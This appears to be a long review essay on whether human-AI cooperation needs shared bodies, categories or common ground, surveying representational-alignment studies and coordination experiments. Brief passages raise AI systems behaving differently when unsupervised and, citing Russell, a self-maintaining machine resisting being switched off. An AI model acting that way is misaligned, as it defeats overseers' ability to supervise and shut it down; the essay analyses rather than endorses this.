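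Manheim's remedy is contact with the world and with other people. He thinks AI has already moved in this direction, as models have gained memory, search and the ability to run the code they write. But systems that can act and learn from the results can also do harm. People want to trust a system before they give it access to the world, and he argues that they have no good reason to trust it until they know that its words are tied to the world. He doesn't call the problem insoluble. Hospitals face a milder version with trainee surgeons, who can't become competent without operating, so they let trainees do a little at a time under supervision. This works less well if a system can behave differently when unsupervised.

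His remedy requires an AI system's words to be constrained by the same world as ours, but it doesn't require the system to have any particular kind of body. This would fit the workable-mapping reading.

### Embedding AI in a shared world

In "Shared Worlds, Shared Minds" (2025), Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr and Karl Friston propose AI that is embedded both physically and socially. Their proposal uses *active inference*, a theory in which an agent has a generative model that predicts what it will sense. The agent can reduce its prediction errors either by revising the model or by acting to make the predictions come true. If you lift a carton expecting it to be full and your arm flies up, you learn that the carton is lighter than you expected, which you couldn't have learned by looking at it.

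In an earlier article with Paul Cisek and Andy Clark, "Generating Meaning" (2024), the three explained why they think this matters for AI. Living things have to control the interactions that keep them alive, so their models must capture what happens when they act. Generative AI learns its models passively from data. They argue that genuine understanding requires acting on the world, and so constantly testing one's model. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a system that has seen enough traffic lights to predict that yellow will follow green, but cannot work out what to do when the light breaks.

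Active inference also offers an argument for likeness between agents. If I try to predict you while you try to predict me, I have to predict your prediction of my prediction, and so on. Friston and the psychologist Christopher Frith suggest, in "A Duet for One" (2015), that two agents can avoid this regress if both have the same model, because either can then use it to predict the whole exchange. They demonstrate the idea with simulated songbirds.

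This claim is about what would be sufficient to avoid the regress, and other methods can also work. Paul Revere and his lookout agreed on a code, and the owner and the robot use a tray. A shared model becomes more valuable when partners have to improvise. Two musicians who know the same tune can take over from each other at any point, which no reasonable number of lantern signals would allow.

### Cooperation without common ground

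Wallis denies that conversation needs a shared model at all. His example is the pizza line, where the caller's model is of a pizza and the system's is of a procedure. He concedes that engineers have a reason to expect a shared model, because some codes work only if both sides have exactly the same one. For example, a sender can transmit the whole of *War and Peace* with a single bit if the receiver already knows that the message is either that book or one particular other book. Researchers once hoped to treat language as such a code by writing down everything people know in common, but he considers that programme a failure.

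In his account, taken from sociologists who study conversation, one of three things happens when somebody speaks. First, the remark may be so ordinary that nobody notices it. Second, it may be unexpected, but the listener works out why the speaker said it. For example, when a customer asks whether a shop sells stamps and the shopkeeper replies "First or second class?", the reply doesn't answer the question, but the customer easily understands it. Third, if the listener can't account for the remark, the speaker risks disapproval.

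The system Wallis describes has a library of routines, each labelled with a goal such as ordering a pizza. It picks the routine that best fits the caller's words and states its goal, so the caller can object. If the caller asks for a taxi, the system names the pizzeria and asks how it can help. Unlike the organisms in Bennett's model, it infers what somebody wants without having preferences of its own, because it needs only a list of the goals it can serve.

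Wallis's design is a counterexample in principle to the claim that inferring intent requires similar preferences, but it depends on the setting. People who call a pizzeria want one of a few things, and designers who eat pizza themselves wrote the list. If you ask a robot to make the house nice for your mother's visit, no list of reasonable length will cover what you might mean, and Cannon's worry about relevance applies again. The caller must also be able to notice mistakes. A caller can easily correct a system that says "taxi", but will find it much harder to correct one that says "pizza" and then uses an oil the caller is allergic to. Wallis presents an argument and a design, but no results from actual callers.

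The design also bears on whether partners need something at stake. Manheim introduced an April 2025 essay in his newsletter, *Exploring Cooperation*, by asking whether anyone can truly cooperate with an agent that has no stakes in the outcome, and suggested that current AI systems might be faking it. According to Wallis, people work hard to understand one another because society treats those who fail as simple or mad. Such treatment does not harm a telephone system, but the caller repairs misunderstandings out of habit, and Wallis expects callers to continue as long as they treat the system as a person.

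One partner's stakes may be enough for taking an order, which is coordinated action towards one outcome, but commitments are different. If a colleague promises to finish a report by Friday, part of your reason to rely on the promise is that the colleague has something to lose by breaking it. You can have other reasons to rely on a machine without stakes, such as its good record or a company that will pay for its failures. In the second case, you are arguably relying on the company's commitment.

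### Categories inherited from text

Language models suggest a different reply to the enactive argument. People with human bodies and needs wrote the text that these models learn from, so the models may have acquired human categories without the life that produced them. A language model can explain what a keepsake is and why somebody might keep a cracked cup. If it has the category, then an agent can share our categories without sharing our bodies. This would count against the similar-body reading but not against the same-categories reading, whose defenders could say that language models are useful partly because they divide things as we do. (Researchers have measured how closely they do so.)

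One objection is that the model's words are about nothing until a person interprets them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some of a model's internal states and outputs can be about the world without depending on outside interpreters, and that a body or extra senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Part of their argument is that training on human feedback selects outputs by standards that concern the world, such as accuracy.

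Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reach a similar conclusion from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on other speakers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm" because others in his community could tell the difference. If language models are related to that community in the right way, their words can refer as his did.

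Reference is of limited help with cooperation, because people can use a word that refers without sharing the category, which requires treating the same things alike. Putnam could talk about elms, but if you had asked him to cut down the elm and spare the beech, he might have cut down the wrong tree. So even if models' words refer, we would still have to check whether the models sort things as we do.

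Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, answer from an enactive perspective. They open with GPT-3's response to a survey about people's experiences of the Covid pandemic. GPT-3, an early language model, described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, though nobody had felt any of this.

Durt and colleagues argue that meaning is partly embedded in how people use words. Each act of speaking draws on established patterns and slightly changes them, and they compare these patterns to a glove that has been shaped by hands and now guides how they move. A statistical model of the patterns therefore captures some meaning. They reject the usual explanation that the model handles only the form of language and that meaning lies elsewhere, because it would then be hard to see how the model could produce new text that makes sense. But writing is only part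 of how people use language, most languages have no written form, and readers supply much of the context that a text leaves out. Durt and colleagues therefore accept that models inherit something from people but deny that this amounts to understanding.

Durt and colleagues also grant that language models, in a practical sense, seem to know which facts are relevant in many situations, though the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no formal system could be directly sensitive to relevance. They see no reason why this ability shouldn't improve. This is awkward for Cannon, because if a system with no life to maintain can often pick out what matters to us, making it a similar kind of being isn't the only way to make the same things relevant to it.

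An enactivist can reply that nothing matters to the model, which only tracks what matters to people. That may be true, but tracking is enough for clearing a table. A text corpus leaves a more practical gap because it covers general categories and not particular cases. A model can't learn from it that this cup belonged to your grandmother. A human guest wouldn't know that either and would have to ask.

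### Whether likeness would secure cooperation

Humans have similar bodies, needs and categories, and they still fight wars. Cannon concedes that similarity doesn't guarantee aligned values. Some conflicts come from misunderstanding, and greater similarity might prevent those. But two countries can understand each other and still be in conflict because they both want the same river.

Similar needs can even cause conflict. Darwin thought that the struggle for existence was most severe between members of the same species, because they live in the same places and need the same food. Bennett mentions two dogs that hunt together but compete for a mate, with the same categories and much the same feelings in both cases. Understanding another agent also makes that agent easier to deceive, and in Bennett's account manipulation comes before honest communication.

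A standard example from game theory illustrates this with two identical robots that share a charging point. If both take only their share, each gains 3. If both grab more, they get in each other's way and each gains 1. If only one grabs more, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single encounter, each robot does better by grabbing more, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that after each encounter the robots meet again with probability *d*, and that each takes only its share until the other grabs, and from then on always grabs. A robot that never grabs can expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*), and one that grabs at once can expect 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint is at least as good when *d* is ½ or more. The robots are equally alike in both versions, so the different result comes from the chance that they will meet again.

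The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested that likeness alone could be enough for cooperation. He argued that two players who know they reason in exactly the same way should both cooperate, because each can be sure the other will make the same choice. Many decision theorists disagree, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Even if he is right, his argument applies much better to copies of the same program than to people and machines that merely resemble each other.

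Likeness between partners may also be dangerous when one of them is a machine. Cannon's paper is partly motivated by Russell's point that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. The enactive remedy would add a reason that doesn't depend on any goal people set. A precarious, self-maintaining system is concerned above all to keep going, and it would need energy and materials that people may also want. It would understand what it is to have something to lose, and people who tried to switch it off would be threatening to take that away.

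## Whether AI models group things as people do, 2008 to 2026

Language models don't have lives to maintain, but they may have learned human categories from what people write. Researchers test this by comparing a model's similarity judgments with people's. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems' judgments agree. Grouping things as people do doesn't by itself show that a model can cooperate with them.

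### Comparing lists of differences

A brain cell has no obvious counterpart in a neural network, so we can't compare a person with a model by matching up their parts. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed a way round this problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). You choose some items and measure how different the items in each pair are for each system. For people, you can use their ratings of the pairs or differences in the brain activity that the items produce. For a neural network, you can use the distance between the items' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the network uses to encode them. You then calculate how well the two systems' differences correlate. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that these differences show which distinctions a system emphasises and which it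 plays down, and that we can compare individuals and even species in this way.

Suppose people and a model rate how different three things are:

| Pair | People's rating | People's rank | Model's rating | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Dog and sofa | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf and sofa | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs. Here it is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

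This model puts the dog closer to the sofa than to the wolf, even though that score suggests moderate agreement. A model that ranked the three pairs at random would score 0.5 or more half the time. The result also depends on using ranks, which researchers often prefer because people and models may use their scales differently. Correlating the ratings themselves gives about −0.09. Chance matters much less with hundreds of items, but a fairly high correlation can still hide a model's mistakes about one kind of thing.

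The model isn't wrong for every purpose, either. If you are vacuuming up hair, the dog and the sofa belong together.

### Finding the odd one out

In another common test, which needs no rating scale, participants see three things and decide which two are most alike. The third is the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. In the earlier example of the sofa and the wolf, people would pick the sofa as the odd one out and the model would pick the wolf. If a network can't talk, researchers compare its embeddings of the three things, pair by pair, and count the most similar pair as its answer.

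Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of human judgements about 1,854 objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), it contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 participants. These cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three objects, so researchers look for a small number of dimensions that predict the rest. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 such dimensions, including "animal-related", "food-related", "long or thin" and "valuable or precious".

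Guessing would match a given answer a third of the time. We can expect a model to match people's answers on THINGS at most about 67% of the time, because people agree with one another no more often than that. People cooperate despite this disagreement, but many of the choices are arbitrary, such as the one between a suit, a flamingo and a car.

How closely networks match people's groupings depends on their training data. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made many errors even where people's answers were very consistent. Networks trained on both images and text made almost none in those cases. The ImageNet networks did worst on the animal dimension.

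### Objects and words in language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out test to language models and to multimodal models, which also process images. They collected 4.7 million judgements about the 1,854 objects and found 66 dimensions that predicted the models' answers. Most were easy to interpret, and they matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The multimodal models were more consistent with human choices, according to the news agency Xinhua (2025). Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are "not identical to human ones" but have fundamental similarities to them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now old.

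Models resemble people less closely in what we know through our bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' representations of about 4,442 words with human ratings. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed strongly with people outside the sensory and motor domains, but less well on how we perceive things and which movements we make with them. GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with training on images as well as text. The gains extended to ratings that involve touch, although GPT-4 has no sense of touch. Having a body therefore seems to shape human concepts, but a system can make up part of the difference by other means.

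### Categories and typical members

In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how well various things serve as examples of a category. Most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues combined three classic sets of such ratings, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the embeddings of more than 40 language models.

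They first grouped each model's embeddings into clusters of nearby items and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories. A score of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and 1 means the groupings are identical. The models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are much older and simpler, did about as well as recent language models. Broad human categories are apparently easy to learn from patterns in text.

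The models did much worse at judging which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues tested whether a model's embedding for "bird" is closer to its embedding for "robin" than to the one for "penguin". For most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, and the highest correlations were around 0.4. This could matter in practice, because someone who asks for fruit from the shop expects a typical fruit and would be surprised to get a squash.

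But we shouldn't conclude that the models would buy the squash. The test compares embeddings of words, and a model's answers may depend on much more than the distance between two embeddings. If a category is a set of things an agent treats alike, embeddings are only indirect evidence of a model's categories. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

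They also measured how economical the groupings are, by adding two costs. One is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For *N* items in groups of size *n*, this is

log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*

Eight items in two groups of four take 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and the same items in four pairs take 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The other penalty is the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group. Smaller groups take more bits but usually have less spread.

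The models' clusters had a lower (better) total score than the human categories, however many clusters there were. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour compression, while people keep less tidy categories that help them reason flexibly. But the method may explain part of the difference, because the clusters were formed by a procedure designed to minimise spread, which is one of the two parts of the score, and the human categories were not. The models' scores were unrelated to how well they did on a general knowledge test.

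### Levels of abstraction

A vision network may be good at telling dog breeds apart but bad at grouping a dog with a fish rather than with a rug. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) tested this with odd-one-out judgements from 473 people at three levels. Coarse questions involved three quite different kinds of thing, fine questions involved three things of the same kind, and boundary questions involved two things from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the majority of people's, before and after the researchers retrained the networks.

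| Level | Networks before | Networks after | A person compared with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

On coarse questions, the worst network did hardly better than guessing. One network's embeddings put lizards close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. If a robot used this network, and you showed it a dog and told it to keep animals out of the kitchen, it might let a lizard in.

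To retrain the networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large network to predict the human judgements in THINGS. They then used it to answer many new odd-one-out questions, and trained the other networks to give similar answers. After retraining, the networks placed lizards close to other animals. On coarse questions, they matched the majority more often than individual people did. This is possible because a majority answer leaves out individual quirks. The networks' answers also tended to be uncertain on the questions that people took longest to answer.

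Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models did about as well as the better vision networks had before retraining, or slightly better. In 2025, a model that could discuss lizards fluently didn't necessarily group pictures of them as people do. Newer models may have improved.

### Learning from a few examples

Shared groupings should be most useful when someone has little time to explain what they want. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths tested this in "Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning" (2023), using 491 vision models that had to learn new classes from a few labelled pictures. Models whose similarity judgements were either very like or very unlike people's did well, and those in between did worst.

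Someone who always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly is as informative as someone who always answers them correctly, just as a buzz for green served A and B as well as a buzz for red. Someone who is right half the time tells you nothing. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that being aligned with people is often enough for learning well from little data, but isn't necessary.

In a later test, Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the retrained networks a single labelled picture of each class in ten collections of images. Retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases, and made one network 2.7 times as accurate at classifying pets. The retrained networks also did better on unfamiliar kinds of picture. This is better evidence that alignment helps than a comparison between different models, because each network was compared with itself before retraining. However, people had chosen the classes, which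 gave an advantage to networks that group things as people do. The results don't show whether such networks would also be better at finding something that people had overlooked.

### Whether models converge

The networks in these studies differ in design and training, so any similarity between them needs explaining. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola propose that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of the world, whether the models learn from pictures or text. A picture of a dog on a sofa and a sentence describing the scene have the same cause, so a system that learns to predict either one well would have to capture some of the same facts.

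Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that vision networks with very different designs and tasks share a set of dimensions, and that these shared dimensions match human brain activity best. Keeping fewer than ten of them preserved most of a network's similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that, across 162 models, the more widely shared a model's dimensions were, the better they predicted activity in the visual system of macaques.

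Different text models give the same sentence quite different embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, introduced vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any sentence encoded by both. It finds a common space into which both sets of embeddings fit. In two tests, the translated embedding was closest to the right one 99% and 95% of the time, while a standard method for matching two sets of points never ranked the right one first.

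The Talking Heads agents had to point at things to link their categories, whereas vec2vec only needs the two models to arrange their items in much the same way. Similar groupings can therefore make a mapping much easier to find. But this approach doesn't work for every pair that can cooperate. In A and B's sorting task, an item's colour doesn't predict its texture, so no method could translate one into the other, yet A and B sort perfectly.

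### Criticism of the convergence hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because they are larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that a dog in one network might be paired with a teapot in the other, and measured how high the scores could get by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Networks still agreed about which items are nearest neighbours, even when one had learned from pictures and the other from text, but not about how near those neighbours are.

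The dog, the wolf and the sofa show how little agreement about neighbours can require. For people, the wolf's nearest neighbour is the dog, the sofa's is also the dog, and the dog's is the wolf. The model agrees in the first two cases. It therefore gets two out of three, and its only mistake is to put the dog with the sofa. (Guessing would give one and a half on average.)

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that better models are more similar only if we measure similarity by nearest neighbours, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging towards. But *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of neighbours and measures of the overall arrangement differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it isn't obvious how to interpret the contrast between them.

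*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. If part of a network responds to dogs and also to foxes in poor light, it might stand for dogs and sometimes respond wrongly, or it might stand for anything that is either a dog or a fox in poor light. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. It resembles the ambiguity of "bozopite" among the Talking Heads agents. The paper suggests looking at the tasks for which a system uses its representations, and an enactivist would presumably agree.

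Another explanation for the convergence is that people took the photographs and wrote the text, and they mostly photograph and write about what interests them. Similar answers from two students who used the same textbook are weak evidence that the textbook is right. To show that the world itself makes minds converge, we'd need systems whose data people neither produced nor selected.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

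*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect convergence. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI safety, observes that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. A balloon holds a vast number of air molecules, but a few facts, such as its size and the pressure inside, are enough to predict how it will affect someone across the room. He calls this kind of summary an *abstraction*. He claims that most human concepts are abstractions in this sense, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at approximately the same ones because they face the same world.

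If Wentworth is right, the argument for the similar-body reading faces a problem at step 2, the claim that differently organised agents single out different things. He can accept this claim for a tick, which is too simple to need the category of mammals, but deny it for systems that have to predict a great deal. The same-categories reading would be unaffected, but its requirement would be easy to meet.

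Wentworth presents this as an empirical claim, and hopes for an "abstraction thermometer" that could identify the abstractions in an environment. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of his programme, separates the claim that many minds use similar abstractions from his mathematical account of what abstractions are. In that account, an abstraction is information that is repeated across many parts of a system. For example, you can tell that an animal is a dog from almost any of its cells. The review criticises the programme's progress, its methods and its relevance to making AI safe.

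One reader objected in a comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that abstractions may be useful without being the only useful ones. Scientists from rival schools study the same phenomena and sometimes divide them up differently. Colour is also a difficult case for the hypothesis, because exposure to natural scenes did little to give Steels and Belpaeme's simulated agents human colour categories.

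Keepsakes are harder still, because a distant observer would not arrive at the category by examining the cracked cup. But the category helps predict what the cup's owner will do, such as search the bin for the cup. So a system that has to predict people may need some human categories that it would never have formed by studying cups.

### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue that people and machines must align their concepts before they can align their values. Their argument rests on a problem with learning values from behaviour. Suppose Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She could reach the bakery only by cutting through a building, and she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

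Rane and colleagues recommend estimating two things together, what Alice wants and how she sees the situation. Suppose an observer begins by thinking it equally likely that she prefers the bakery or the restaurant, and equally likely that she does or doesn't know about the short cut. That makes four equally likely possibilities:

| Alice prefers | Knows about the short cut? | Goes to the restaurant here? | Goes to a bakery that is on the street? |
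|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bakery | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restaurant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restaurant | No | Yes | No |

Her trip to the restaurant rules out only the first possibility, so there is still a one in three chance that she prefers the bakery. If she also goes to the bakery in another part of town, where it is on the street, only the second possibility is left. An observer who assumed she always knew about short cuts could not explain both trips.

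In simulations with simple mazes, a person took three routes but could reach the preferred goal only once, because they hadn't noticed the short cuts. A program that estimated only preferences was confident that the person preferred the other goal, while one that also estimated what the person had noticed identified the preference correctly. Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% of them inferred the preference correctly, but only 70% did when the person had missed a short cut to the preferred goal. So even people, who have the same kind of body and much the same concepts, often fail to allow for what someone else has overlooked.

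Rane and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse an observer could do by ignoring how Alice sees the situation:

gap ≤ γ*R*/(1 − γ)² × *m*

Here *R* is the largest reward available at any step, γ is how much each later step counts compared with the one before, and *m* is the largest mismatch between what an action really does and what she thinks it does. If she is sure that an open door is locked, *m* is 2. With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the limit is then 180, although no route could be worth more than 10 in total. For mistakes this large, we can't use the formula to estimate the harm, and the simulations are better evidence.

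Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) write in *Concept Alignment* that we must align concepts "before we can even attempt to align values". The maze study supports a weaker claim. The successful program represents the streets differently from Alice. It treats the building as unlocked and allows for the possibility that she doesn't know it is. It needs concepts rich enough to describe both views, and a way to work out which one is hers. This is closer to the workable-mapping reading than to the same-categories reading. It also fits the simulations in which the program estimated Alice's view and her preferences at the same time, and so did not have to align its concepts first.

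The researchers gave the program the right set of options (noticing the short cuts or not), and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more features.

### Similar geometry and similar significance

Two agents can agree completely about which things are alike but disagree about which of them matter. Suppose a person values a cracked cup at 3, a plate at 0 and a used napkin at −1, while a robot reverses the scale and values the cup at −3, the plate at 0 and the napkin at 1. For both, the cup and plate differ by 3, the plate and napkin by 1, and the cup and napkin by 4. Their lists of differences therefore correlate perfectly, and both would pick the cup as the odd one out. But if they could save only one of the three from a fire, the person would save the cup and the robot would save the napkin.

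A test that uses only similarity can't show how a model would act on its groupings. A model may group a ring with a crown on the dimension "valuable or precious", or a knife with a gun on the one for weapons and danger, but that doesn't tell us whether it would protect the ring or keep the knife away from a child. So even a perfect score wouldn't answer Cannon's argument, which is about what is relevant to an AI system rather than what it treats as similar.

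Direct ratings are more informative. Xu and colleagues' study included emotion ratings for its words, and a model that reversed the scale would match them poorly. The strong agreement outside the sensory and motor domains therefore suggests that language models can report what people find good or bad. A model could do this without valuing the same things itself, but the ability does people little good unless the model also handles what they value with more care.

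To find out whether a model does the equivalent, we would have to give it a choice in which protecting one thing means not finishing its task, for example leaving half the table uncleared to avoid knocking over a vase. We would also have to test it on particular objects, not just kinds of object. THINGS has one picture for each kind of object, and people judge the pictures without any context, so these tests leave out facts such as who owns a cup.

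## How people and AI systems coordinate in practice, 2019 to 2026

Tests of similarity use judgments a model makes on its own. Researchers have also had people and AI systems work on the same task, which shows whether they can cooperate and sometimes why they can't. In the best-known early experiments, the task was to make soup.

### Cooks that trained with copies of themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and easily get in each other's way. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both earn 20 points.

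A common way to train a game-playing program is *self-play*, in which it plays with copies of itself and learns to repeat whatever earns points. Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why it suits competition better than cooperation. If a program expects perfect play from its opponent and chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, it might get 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. If it expects perfect play from a partner and chooses a move that should earn them both 8, they might get only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

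Agents trained with copies of themselves also settle on habits that other partners don't know about. In one kitchen, the cooks have to walk round a central counter, and either direction works if both take it. For each part of the job, these self-play agents usually expected one particular direction. People had no such preference, so the agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the upper of two pots, and waited for soup from it while the person was filling the lower one.

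Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a simple program to imitate them. They then trained a new agent with that program as its partner. In the final test, sixty people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The new agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. The difference was larger with simulated people, perhaps because real people learn how a partner behaves and work around it.

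Mismatched categories can't explain much of this. The kitchens contained very few kinds of object, and the researchers gave the self-play agents a separate map of where each kind was. The agents lacked a good model of what people would do next. When Carroll and colleagues used each agent's own behaviour to predict people's moves, the self-play agents' behaviour was a poor predictor.

An agent may not need to predict people in particular. Training with a clumsy, erratic partner might simply teach it to cope with more situations. Later work gives this explanation some support, though Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely to explain their results. In "Collaborating with Humans without Human Data" (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with many different self-play agents, including versions saved before they became skilled. The agent had never encountered human play, yet it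 scored higher with people than an agent trained with an imitation of them. "Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration" (2023) describes an agent trained with deliberately varied conventions. In a study with 25 people, it was the only one of four agents to do better than an expert human partner in the kitchen with the central counter. "CooT" (2025) introduces an agent that adjusts to its partner during play.

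Varied training partners are less useful if they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The agent could tell tomatoes from onions, but its training partners had all been trying to score as many points as possible, while this person also wanted to avoid onions.

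### Naming shapes with a language model

Unlike cooks, who can watch each other, a person and a language model mostly have to rely on words. Several groups have used models that can process images to repeat the tangram experiment of the 1980s, in which students' descriptions of odd shapes became shorter over several rounds.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on a task in which one partner described a figure and the other picked it out of ten. Both then learned whether the choice was right. The partners swapped roles after each turn and went through all ten figures five times.

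| Partners | Right choices, first round | Right choices, last round | Words per description, first round | Words per description, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |

People usually compared a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. Two copies of GPT-5 used comparisons alone just 5% of the time, and mostly listed shapes or mixed the two methods. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore told GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep its descriptions short. A description might then start as "leaping dancer" with a list of details and end as just "leaping dancer". With these instructions, mixed pairs (a person and GPT-5) used descriptions as short as those of human pairs, and 59% of people took GPT-5 for a human. Two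 copies of GPT-5 still did very well together, but mixed pairs remained less accurate than human pairs.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see and hear, which is close to saying they need the same categories. But they infer this mainly by ruling out the length and style of the descriptions as explanations, and they didn't measure how GPT-5 groups the figures. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) gives some independent support. In that study, models read transcripts of tangram games between people and guessed the figures. According to Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, those models improved quickly when they had relevant earlier conversation, but their mistakes didn't closely match people's.

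This evidence suggests that similar interpretations help cooperation, but not that cooperation requires them. The mixed pairs were right about 70% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Jones and colleagues also didn't let matchers ask questions, although the matchers in the original experiment contributed a lot to finding a good description.

Two copies of a model can use the same words without having built up any common ground. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with recordings of 42 human pairs. They also created artificial pairs of players who had never communicated, by combining turns from different games in which players had described the same figure at a similar stage. In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained wording that both partners used, compared with almost none in artificial human pairs.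 For GPT-5, the figure was about 98% in both real and artificial pairs.

A label such as "the batman" works because the partner was there when it came up. GPT-5 tended to use descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", which any other copy could have produced. Its turns were also about eight times as long as people's, so some overlap was almost inevitable. Even so, GPT-5 succeeded in 95% of rounds with a vocabulary it had before the game began. When partners are copies, similar training can apparently substitute for much of the common ground that people rely on.

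It can't be the full explanation, since the copies in Jones and colleagues' game started at 56% and improved. Perhaps they had similar descriptions from the start but needed feedback to learn which figure each description was meant for.

### Questions, corrections and brevity

Free conversation alone doesn't ensure that people and AI systems coordinate well. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had partners match photographs of 12 baskets over four rounds while chatting as much as they liked. The AI partner was GPT-5.2 at its lowest reasoning setting. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% but fell by roughly 15 points a round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy was poor from the start and didn't improve.

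GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, or added new details to a description that had already worked. As matcher, it repeated long descriptions in full where people wrote "got it". Its instructions were to confirm things when necessary, but it confirmed them constantly, even when nothing was in doubt. Some people asked it questions at first and then gave up.

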